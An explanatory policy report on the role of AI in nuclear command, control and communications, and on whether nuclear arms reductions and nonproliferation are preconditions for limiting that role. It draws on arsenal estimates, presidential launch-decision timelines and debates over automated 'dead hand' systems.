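# Nuclear arms reductions and nonproliferation as conditions for limiting AI in nuclear weapons systems

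## Nuclear arsenals, nuclear command and the uses of AI in them

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all nine are replacing or upgrading the missiles, submarines, aircraft and command systems used to deliver and control them. The larger nuclear powers are also adopting artificial intelligence (AI) across their armed forces, including in some of the systems that would warn of a nuclear attack and help leaders respond. Several governments have promised that a person, not a machine, will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Some governments and arms control advocates doubt that these promises will hold on their own. They think states will keep AI out of nuclear decisions only if they also cut their arsenals and strengthen the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

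### Nonproliferation, arms control, reductions and disarmament

Nonproliferation means preventing more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and its main instrument is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept international inspection of their civil nuclear plants, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five "nuclear-weapon states", which had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), may keep their weapons for the time being but undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. The wider term "nuclear-armed states" also covers India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, making nine in all.

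Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, deployment or use of weapons, and it does not always require reductions. New START, a 2010 US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, capped each side's deployed long-range ("strategic") warheads at 1,550. Russia declared 1,549 of them in September 2022, on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's factsheet *Nuclear Weapons*. The factsheet also cites a US intelligence estimate that Russia had 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range warheads, which the treaty did not limit. Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement comply with it. Under New START, the two sides exchanged data on their forces and inspected each other's bases.

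Reductions are cuts in the number of warheads or of the missiles and bombers that carry them. A treaty may require them, or a government may make them on its own. The US stockpile shrank from 3,822 warheads in September 2017 to 3,748 in September 2023, although no treaty limited its size. Those figures come from US declassifications collected in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps up to date. The global total has fallen far below its 1986 level of about 70,300 warheads, and most of that decline happened in the 1990s.

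Disarmament means reducing nuclear arsenals to zero, or reducing them with that explicit aim. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons for every state that joins, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### The nine arsenals in January 2026

Published warhead numbers differ widely depending on what the analyst counts. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. A state's military stockpile adds the warheads in central storage, which crews would have to prepare and load before use. The total inventory adds retired warheads that still await dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give these estimates for January 2026:

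| State | Total inventory | Military stockpile | Deployed | Direction of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 | Possibly rising; the latest increase is largely a revised estimate |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 | Stable or falling slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 | Rising |
| France | 370 | 290 | 280 | Stable in 2025; growth planned |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | Stable in 2025; ceiling raised to 260 |
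| India | 190 | 190 | 12 | Rising |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | None | Stable in 2025; growth expected |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | None | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | None | Rising |
| World | 12,187 | 9,745 | 4,012 | Rising |

The total inventory of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Stockpiles, the weapons available for use, grew by roughly 130 during 2025. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of all stockpiled weapons. Between 2,100 and 2,200 deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles kept at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

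These numbers warrant some caution. The same analysts produce the FAS and SIPRI totals, so the match between them is not independent confirmation. The US figure is based on declassified data, but Israel has never confirmed that it has an arsenal, and the estimates for India, Pakistan and North Korea rely on how much plutonium and enriched uranium each has probably made. Secrecy is also growing. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and France followed in early 2026.

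### Second strike, counterforce and launch on warning

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments secure it mainly by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy. They send submarines on patrol and put missiles in hardened silos or on trucks that move around. Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps the most important reason for the current round of modernisation is that states want to keep this capability as their adversaries improve both their offences and their defences.

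Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces and command system rather than, say, its cities. Missiles with several warheads, each steered to its own target, make such attacks more efficient. Kristensen and Korda explain that one of these missiles can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. A government that fears this kind of attack may want to launch its own missiles before they are destroyed.

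Under a launch-on-warning policy, a state launches its nuclear weapons after its sensors indicate an incoming attack but before the attack lands. Russia and the United States have for decades defended keeping missiles on high alert as protection against a disarming strike. The US Defense Department assesses that China is now moving to a similar "early warning counterstrike" strategy, although China still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

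De-alerting means making physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch. The simplest form is to store warheads apart from missiles. Pakistan appears to do this with its whole arsenal, and China still does it with most of its own.

### Rules, trained models and language models

"AI" covers very different kinds of software, so statements about AI in nuclear systems are hard to interpret without knowing which kind is meant. The oldest kind is rule-based. Engineers write the rules in advance, and the program applies them, for example by sounding an alarm if a sensor records heat above a certain level along a certain path. Such a program can be wrong, but an engineer can usually trace why. In 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko early-warning system falsely reported incoming US missiles. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear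 Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate a false positive, an alarm with no attack behind it. A false negative is a real attack that the system misses.

Machine learning works from examples instead. Developers show a model many past cases, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal values until its outputs fit them. The trained model can find patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, though its developers may be unable to say how it reached a given answer. Training also requires data, and Su and colleagues note that history offers very few nuclear crises to learn from. This shortage matters much more for a model that would interpret an adversary's behaviour in a crisis than for one that recognises engine faults.

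Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning models trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They can summarise intelligence, compare plans or draft options for a commander. Developers also build them into "agents", programs that carry out a series of actions on other computer systems with little or no supervision.

In February 2025 some thirty officials, academics and other specialists met in Washington to discuss the state of AI in nuclear command. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States already used rule-based AI at several points, for example to combine early-warning data from multiple command centres, and was probably exploring machine learning. The participants could not tell whether it was considering generative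 AI, which includes language models.

### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders to its nuclear forces. Every state organises it differently. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems, and that many more conventional systems feed into them. According to Su and colleagues, the term in China refers mainly to the software of the technical command systems.

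Experts disagree on whether AI is already part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly. The FAS workshop had concluded months earlier that AI was present in parts of the US system, mainly in early warning and signal processing, and Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI and machine learning now contribute to the operation of many NC3 systems. Much of the disagreement depends on whether rule-based programs count as AI and maintenance software counts as NC3, and the rest is due to secrecy. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found far more official material on the United States than on China, and almost nothing on nuclear uses from India. Her survey leaves out the other six nuclear-armed states. An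 inventory of known uses therefore leans heavily towards the United States, which publishes the most.

The first stage is detection, in which infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines and ground radars later track the missile. The US Defense Department reports that China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre in three to four minutes. AI could sift sensor data faster than operators can and flag unusual activity before any launch. The rule-based merging of warning data in the United States is part of this stage. Saalman lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese equipment that probably uses AI, but she relies largely on technical journals, media and industry reports for these entries. This evidence does not establish whether any state lets a trained model classify an event as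 an attack.

Officers must then assess whether the reported attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Russia and the United States require two independent methods of detection, typically satellite and radar, to agree before they treat a warning as valid. China appears to be building a system on the same principle. At this step AI could combine satellite data with intelligence reports, or try to predict what an adversary will do next. US forces already use some of the relevant tools outside NC3. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies computer vision to military imagery, and US federal agencies are piloting language models. Shanahan warns that the output of such tools can end up in assessments that later inform nuclear decisions, sometimes without any record that AI was involved. Whether this happens, and how often, is not public.

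In the United States, the president then consults military and civilian advisers, who present options that planners have prepared from data on both sides' forces, geography and likely threats. Decision support is software that filters information, assesses a situation or proposes options to a human who decides. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, suggested that during a nuclear war an AI system might show the president which targets other weapons had already destroyed, or which mattered little for the political aim.

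Official plans are most explicit about this step, though still vague. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan quotes this testimony in the same article where he finds no evidence of intent to integrate AI directly, so he presumably takes it to concern the information around the decision, not the formal procedure. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, is less cautious. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, he describes the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into nuclear command and control, though he names no particular system. Kristensen and Korda explicitly assume that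 AI does not yet have a main role in crisis decision support.

Governments have said most about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control means that a person, not a machine, makes this decision, though states differ on what else it requires. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year, and China joined the United States in a shorter statement in 2024. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the policy, said in the ChinaTalk interview that people misread it as "no AI in NC3". He said it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves room for AI throughout early warning and detection. No government has published a list of the actions it considers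 critical to informing a decision, so much of what the US commitment requires is unclear.

Once a leader has decided, the order has to reach the crews, who must be able to tell that it is genuine. States duplicate the links on the ground, in the air, at sea and in space so that some survive an attack. In China, according to a study that Saalman cites, a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the joint headquarters that run conventional campaigns. The FAS workshop participants thought that AI could help verify a sender's identity and a signal's integrity, and might eventually keep operations going when an enemy has cut communications. Saalman identifies signs of AI in diagnostics for the US NC3 network, including a terminal that carries messages to bomber crews. But the workshop participants observed that much of the network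 is too old to run modern AI.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to send launch orders to its surviving missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. It is the best-known automated system for sending launch orders, and it was built without machine learning. Russia has kept a version of it, but how much human action that version requires is secret.

The last step is the launch and the flight to the target. AI could steer a missile around defences or help it recognise its target. Vaddi said that no US nuclear delivery system currently has such autonomous capabilities, though he could imagine a president one day approving a general option and leaving autonomous systems already in the region to find their assigned targets. Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and US officials have warned that it could be used by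 accident. For China, Saalman reports AI-related guidance and manoeuvring in hypersonic glide vehicles and in the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Such guidance software acts after someone has ordered the launch. Little public information is available about how much it can change once the missile is in the air.

Many of the documented uses fall outside this sequence, in the upkeep of the forces. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI serves mainly in support functions such as predicting when parts will fail, running training simulators and routinely monitoring nuclear forces. Saalman cites US reports indicating that AI is used in maintenance and planning for the B-52H bomber. She also notes that the US national laboratories, which design and maintain the country's warheads, use OpenAI models, and she found signs of AI in the production of India's nuclear-capable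 Agni and Prithvi missiles. The FAS workshop participants broadly agreed that maintenance and force management carried little risk, and placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses.

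## What it means to call arms reductions a prerequisite

A prerequisite is something that has to be in place before something else can happen. When people say that nuclear reductions are a prerequisite for limiting AI in nuclear systems, they could mean any of four things:

- Necessity: without reductions, no limit on AI will last.
- Enabling: reductions make limits on AI more likely, or more stable.
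- Sequence: governments should negotiate reductions first and limits on AI afterwards.
- Fairness: states without nuclear weapons will accept rules on AI as legitimate only if the nuclear-weapon states honour their duty to disarm.

Evidence against one of these claims can leave the other three untouched, so it matters which one an advocate is making.

### Reductions as a necessary condition

On the necessity reading, nuclear-armed states might agree to limit AI while keeping their arsenals, but the agreement would eventually fail. To refute this, a critic would need one example of a limit that nuclear-armed states kept through a serious crisis and a change of government while their arsenals stayed the same size or grew. The limit would also have to forbid something a military wanted to do, since states can easily keep a promise not to do something they never planned. Defenders of the claim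 should say in advance how long a limit must last to count as durable, because otherwise they can dismiss any surviving limit by saying it has not failed yet.

Supporters of disarmament come close to saying that arms reductions must precede limits on AI. In *Latin America's Long Game*, an essay for the national security publication Lawfare, Anduiza (2026) writes that total nuclear disarmament "might be the answer" to one of the hardest problems in grand strategy. Disarmament would be sufficient to keep AI out of nuclear command, because a state with no nuclear weapons has no nuclear command system to automate, but that doesn't make it necessary. Anduiza also describes Latin American governments as already pushing to keep AI out of nuclear command, without waiting for disarmament.

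Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons object to nuclear deterrence itself, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In a 2025 declaration quoted by Acheson (2025) in *Nuclear Ban Daily, Vol. 5, No. 3*, they argued that deterrence depends on the existence of nuclear risk. The director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) denied that states can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Her view could lead someone to conclude that rules on AI will fail too, but it does not require that conclusion, and supporters of the ban treaty still ask for such rules. South Africa, which chaired the treaty's first review conference in late 2026, has called on nuclear-armed states to keep "meaningful human control" over their weapons until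 they eliminate them. This shows that South Africa wants human control now, but it does not prove that South Africa rejects the necessity reading, because a government can demand something that it doesn't expect to last.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, comes closest to a formal claim of necessity. In it, states reaffirmed that eliminating nuclear weapons is "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. On this view, elimination is necessary for complete safety from nuclear weapons, which is a different goal from a durable limit on AI.

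### Reductions as a help

On the enabling reading, arms reductions make limits on AI more likely. Kimball of the Arms Control Association holds a version of this view. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a July speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates, Kimball (2026) proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers (missile launchers and bombers) at current numbers. He put these at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, an estimated 550 for China, including silos that do not yet hold missiles, and about 96 for France and the United Kingdom together. He said the freeze could reduce tensions and improve the environment for talks on nuclear risks, including understandings about AI. A freeze requires no reductions, so his condition is easier to meet than the word "prerequisite" suggests.

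Evidence against a claim of this kind would have to be a pattern across several cases. For example, states that froze or cut their forces might then automate warning and decision support as fast as other states, or their limits on AI might collapse as often as limits agreed without reductions. With only nine nuclear-armed states and few treaties to compare, such a pattern would be hard to confirm or rule out.

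A pattern that supported the claim would also be hard to interpret. In his September essay, Kimball wrote that neither measures to reduce nuclear risk nor new caps on arsenals are possible without sustained, serious dialogue among the major nuclear-armed states. Here he does name dialogue as a necessary condition. If he is right, better relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing could produce both arms reductions and limits on AI in the same few years, even if neither had helped the other.

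### Reductions first

Calling arms reductions a prerequisite can mean that governments should negotiate them before limits on AI. This advice about order is separate from the claim that reductions are necessary. Someone could believe that no limit on AI will survive without reductions and still want to negotiate the limit first, because software is changing faster than missile forces. Putting reductions first would look like poor advice if governments that started with AI reached commitments early and then found it easier to discuss their arsenals, or if governments that insisted on reductions first ended up with neither.

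The best reason for putting reductions first is the worry that nuclear-armed states will offer talks and rules on AI in place of disarmament. Mexico expressed a general form of this worry at the NPT review conference in May 2026. In its *Statement of the Mexican Delegation at the Closing Plenary* (2026), it objected that dialogue among the nuclear-weapon states is not a disarmament measure and may even "idealize a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly likewise affirmed in resolution 80/23 that measures to reduce nuclear risk are no substitute for disarmament.

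Mexico, however, seems to want disarmament and rules on AI at the same time, and does not ask anyone to postpone the rules. When the conference opened, Ochoa Martínez (2026), in *Intervención del Subsecretario para Asuntos Multilaterales y Derechos Humanos*, set out four Mexican priorities. The second, on reducing nuclear risk, included human control of nuclear weapons "for as long as these weapons exist", and the third included disarmament. The closing statement also expressed regret over a missed chance to deal with AI in nuclear command.

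So does Kimball, although he calls his freeze a "first step". In the same speech he asked for commitments on human control that could come before the freeze. In September he urged Presidents Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risk reduction and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems at a single summit. Some analysts would reverse the order. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, expects discussion of AI in nuclear command to meet resistance and even backlash. Alvira would begin with less political uses, such as AI that helps the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civil nuclear plants, hoping that limited cooperation there leads to more.

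### Reductions as a matter of fairness

Mexico also states the moral idea behind the fairness reading most clearly. Ochoa Martínez called the exchange of promises behind the NPT a "grand bargain". He said the treaty had met many of its nonproliferation aims but progress on disarmament was virtually nonexistent. At the closing session, Mexico demanded that the nuclear-weapon states meet their obligations under the treaty as fully as others meet theirs. Mexico belongs to the New Agenda Coalition with Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa. The group blamed unmet disarmament obligations for "unprecedented levels of nuclear risk" in the title of a 2024 paper, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee*.

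None of this is a threat to reject rules on AI. In its closing statement, Mexico promised that states without nuclear weapons would keep meeting their own obligations whatever happened. Votes at the United Nations also count against the simple version of the fairness reading. Disarmament had already stalled when the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, yet only states without nuclear weapons voted for it. The nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained, as RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, pointed out.

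A defender of the fairness reading could answer that this vote was a poor test. The rules in the resolution apply to the command systems of nuclear-armed states, so other states gave up nothing by supporting them. A rule that restricted every country's military AI would be a harder test. So would an agreement that described certain nuclear uses of AI as responsible, since many supporters of the ban treaty deny that anyone can handle nuclear weapons responsibly. If states without nuclear weapons accepted measures like these while arsenals were growing, the fairness reading would be very hard to defend.

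### The causal argument

Fairness aside, the case for tying AI to arms reductions depends on a claim about what causes militaries to automate. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear postures, meaning the way states build, deploy and alert their forces, leave leaders very little time to decide in a crisis.
2. This time pressure drives militaries to automate warning, assessment and planning.
3. Reductions, or stronger norms against nuclear weapons, ease the time pressure.
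4. Therefore reductions and stronger norms help to limit AI in nuclear systems.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth reasonably follows, but it supports only the enabling reading. The claim that arms reductions are necessary also requires that nothing else could relieve the pressure and that no agreement could restrain states despite it. The claim that reductions must come first requires a premise about bargaining, for instance that nuclear-armed states would use early rules on AI as an excuse to avoid cuts. Even the fourth step is only about motives, and a military with less reason to automate may still do so if the tools are cheap and its contractors already sell them.

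The second step is open to doubt because militaries give other reasons for adopting AI. Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the current head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission. The benefit he named was help interpreting vast streams of data, and he linked the change to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. These reasons have little to do with the few minutes a president might have after a warning, and they would remain if the president had hours. Correll's predecessor did talk about faster decisions, and the command does far more than handle warnings, so this testimony doesn't refute the second step. But it suggests that time pressure is one of several causes of AI adoption.

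AI may also create time pressure itself. Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's mission to the United Nations, told an ICAN forum in November 2026 that the speed of AI processing could shorten the time for decisions and leave less room to defuse a crisis (Karim 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). When one side's forces operate faster, the other side has less time to respond and more reason to automate. If this feedback loop is strong, it weakens the case for reductions as a prerequisite, because limits on AI would ease some of the pressure even with arsenals unchanged, and cuts in warheads would leave some of it in place.

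The third step depends heavily on which weapons a state gives up. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) uses the example of vulnerable missiles in silos. A state that got rid of them would no longer have to decide whether to launch them on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous. Retiring the same number of warheads from submarines on patrol would not bring this benefit. Nonproliferation contributes even less directly. Keeping a tenth state from acquiring nuclear weapons would spare its rivals a new source of short-notice attack warnings, but it would not give leaders in Washington or Moscow more time to judge a warning about each other.

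### Which uses of AI to limit

Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and national security, thinks the assumption made so far, that less AI in nuclear systems would be good, is too crude. He argues that AI is a way of programming computers, which nuclear forces use everywhere. At one extreme, he thinks it would be absurd to let AI decide to launch, and he knows of no serious proposal to do it. At the other, an officer in nuclear command uses AI when a word processor completes a phrase, and nobody objects. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes, and Lin wants governments to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each one.

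He offers six criteria. A use is less risky if:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies already use something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against a known right answer;
- the rest of the system still works when the AI fails; and
- some independent safeguard can contain the worst failure.

Lin does not combine these criteria into a score, because they measure different things, but the more of them a use meets, the better the case for it. Predicting when a missile part will fail does well on them, while judging what an adversary intends does badly because there is no clear right answer to check against.

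Some uses of AI might make nuclear weapons safer by strengthening human control. AI could help officers resolve conflicting warning signals more quickly, although Lin accepts that it might also produce more false ones. The US Defense Department continuously reviews the people who work with its nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug use or security violations. AI could flag records for a human reviewer, and it could also check the identity of someone entering a weapons site, for example by the way they walk.

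Even some who want limits on AI accept part of this. Fausto told the ICAN forum that AI might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately. Japan abstained in the First Committee vote on the UN resolution, citing the balance between the opportunities and risks of AI, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are so fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats.

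Advocates of limits reply that AI can do harm without launching anything, by distorting what leaders see and which choices they consider. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out creative ways of ending a crisis. He also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice over one's own judgement. Lin raises the same problem, imagining a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would still make the decision, so the state could say it had kept a human in the loop, but the leader would know only what the AI had supplied.

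Lin's best example is a false alarm from November 1979, when somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer. He thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone had to check information beyond the sensor data to see that the alarm was false. This is a thought experiment, and engineers might design a system that also checked other sources, but the problem is serious for any system that relies only on sensor data. Lin's evidence for automation bias among nuclear decision-makers is weaker. He supports the general idea with a consultancy's web page and a Forbes article, neither of which is a study of officers with nuclear duties.

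Lin and Kimball therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kimball would allow AI in early warning if it were physically disconnected from the authority to launch. He also wants to use automation to preserve human control, through "firebreaks" in command systems that would block any step towards nuclear use until a person approved it. Both also recognise that some of the danger lies outside nuclear systems. Lin describes a conventional war in which an AI with authority to attack satellites destroys some that also support the other side's nuclear forces. A rule covering only nuclear command would not prevent this.

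Kimball and Lin differ most clearly over using AI to select nuclear targets. Kimball would forbid AI-assisted software from selecting them, whether for war plans drawn up in advance or for strikes during a war. Lin considers selection during a war risky, but he gives preplanned target selection as an example of a safer use because officers have time to review the results. But time for review is only one of his criteria. Nobody can test a nuclear war plan against a real nuclear war, so reviewers could check the software's arithmetic and data but would have no right answer to compare with its choice of targets.

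## What pushes states to automate nuclear decisions

The causal argument for arms reductions depends on the claims that leaders would have very little time in a nuclear crisis and that this shortage drives militaries to automate. Enough is public about US procedures to test the first claim in some detail. Testing the second requires comparing time pressure with the other reasons for automating, some of which would remain after deep cuts to arsenals.

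### How much time a president has

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in 2024. Advisers would join the president in an emergency conference after a warning, but they have no veto. They include the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

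The most detailed public timeline is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019), by Bruce Blair, a Princeton disarmament specialist and former missile launch officer. It goes minute by minute through a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which take up to 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine takes only about 15, according to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin 2019), an article by two US deterrence specialists. The right-hand column below is a calculation that applies Blair's durations to that shorter flight, and neither source gives it as an estimate.

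| Step | Land-based missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| Ground radars confirm the attack | 10 to 15 | Not given |
| Deadline for the president's decision | 17 | 5 |
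| US silo missiles launch | 22 to 27 | 10 to 15 |
| First enemy warheads land | 27 to 30 | 15 |
| Time left after the briefing | 7 minutes | None |

After the president decides to launch, he has to prove his identity with a code, the Pentagon's war room has to format and send the order, and the missile crews have to check it. Blair allows about five minutes for these steps and another five to fire the whole silo force, so the deadline for a decision is about ten minutes before the first warheads land. In the submarine case that is minute 5, when staff may still be trying to reach the president. If he decided as soon as the briefing ended, at minute 10, the first missiles would leave their silos just as the warheads arrived.

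The actual time available could be longer or shorter than this. A submarine-launched missile might need more than 15 minutes to reach US silos, which are far inland, and staff could save time by skipping steps. But Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. The president would then have no warning, so faster decision-making software would not help.

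Even in the land-based case, the president could have less than seven minutes. The two-sensor rule requires radars to confirm what the satellites detect, and in Blair's timeline the radars report between minutes 10 and 15. A president who waited for them would have two to seven minutes left. This may explain why published estimates differ so much. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the president two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that an attack is real. Lowther and McGiffin put the maximum at six minutes, while Blair had earlier said ten, according to The Japan Times (2017). The US nonprofit NTI's figure of 18 to 28 minutes covers the whole process from detection to decision.

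All these estimates assume that the president wants to launch the silo missiles before the attack destroys them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, studied the problem at the request of Congress. Its report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), found that the pressure applies mainly to silo missiles, because they cannot move. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases if there is enough warning. If an enemy attacked only a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other missiles and little reason to hurry. The pressure to decide within minutes would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which the study calls the most dangerous but least likely case.

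Chambers and colleagues describe other situations in which a president might want to act fast, such as responding to a limited nuclear strike on an ally, but these would usually leave hours or days to decide. A president may also choose to wait in any of them, and successive administrations have said they do not rely on launching under attack.

Historical evidence also suggests that the deadline comes from silos. A 1968 history by the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command, quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to the threat that Soviet submarine missiles posed to US silos. The first premise of the causal argument therefore holds for a large attack on vulnerable missiles, but not for nuclear postures in general.

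### Why Britain has no such deadline

All of Britain's own nuclear warheads are for missiles on submarines, and the navy always keeps at least one of these submarines at sea. A surprise attack on Britain would probably leave that submarine untouched. The prime minister would gain almost nothing by firing before the attack landed, and could spend hours finding out what had happened and who was responsible.

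Britain has a low-technology way to prepare for an attack that kills its government before it can order retaliation. Each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort, which the submarine's crew keep in a safe. If the commander concludes that the government no longer exists, he opens the letter and follows its instructions. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, suggested that the United States could do the same. But the prime minister writes without knowing what the war will look like, and a commander who has lost contact has to work out whether Britain has been destroyed or his radio has failed. However, a person makes that judgement and has time to do so.

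Britain has more time to make a nuclear decision because it keeps its weapons on submarines, not because its arsenal is small. If its 225 warheads were in silos, the prime minister would face much the same deadline as a US president, and perhaps more pressure, because a smaller force is easier to destroy in one attack. Britain's force gains little from a faster decision, which probably made it easier for Britain to promise human control in 2022. Britain may still have reasons to use AI, since it has old equipment to replace and more data than its analysts can read.

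### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

Some leaders fear that an attack will kill them, or cut them off from their nuclear forces, before they can respond. Chambers and colleagues note that a president with this fear might order strikes early, while the command system still worked. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system in response to the same fear.

Former Soviet officers have described Perimeter in interviews, but their accounts differ on some points. In the best-known version, the leadership first had to activate the system during a crisis. The system then automatically looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If there had been explosions and the high command was silent, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders in flight to the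 surviving missiles. Lowther and McGiffin, who rely on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, similarly write that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" only once the leadership had given the order. They also cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, as saying that Russia has improved the system.

Perimeter may have reduced time pressure, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. This only works if the system waits for evidence that weapons have detonated, as Perimeter reportedly did.

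Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving the US president so little time to respond that the existing command system might fail. They proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stressed that, unlike Perimeter, their system would act on its own assessment of an incoming threat. It would not have to wait for an explosion, so a false warning could start a war.

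The article caused alarm. In *Strangelove redux*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) summed it up as giving AI control over the launch button. This fairly describes the effect, although the president would have picked the responses beforehand. O'Brien attacked the premise as well as the solution. He pointed out that on a long flight path, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning, even if they cannot tell where it will land. Poseidon, the Russian nuclear torpedo, can threaten ports but cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarine cruise missiles are a real danger to Washington, but O'Brien doubted that it had grown since the Cold War.

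O'Brien also doubted that a computer would have reliable data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, but conceded that a computer has no series of nuclear wars to learn from. O'Brien added that a Go program always receives the true position of every piece, whereas in a war an enemy feeds false information to sensors and then destroys some of them, along with the networks that carry their data. People would struggle with this too, but he saw no sign that a computer would do better. He preferred cheaper ways to keep a president in command, such as mobile command posts and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft.

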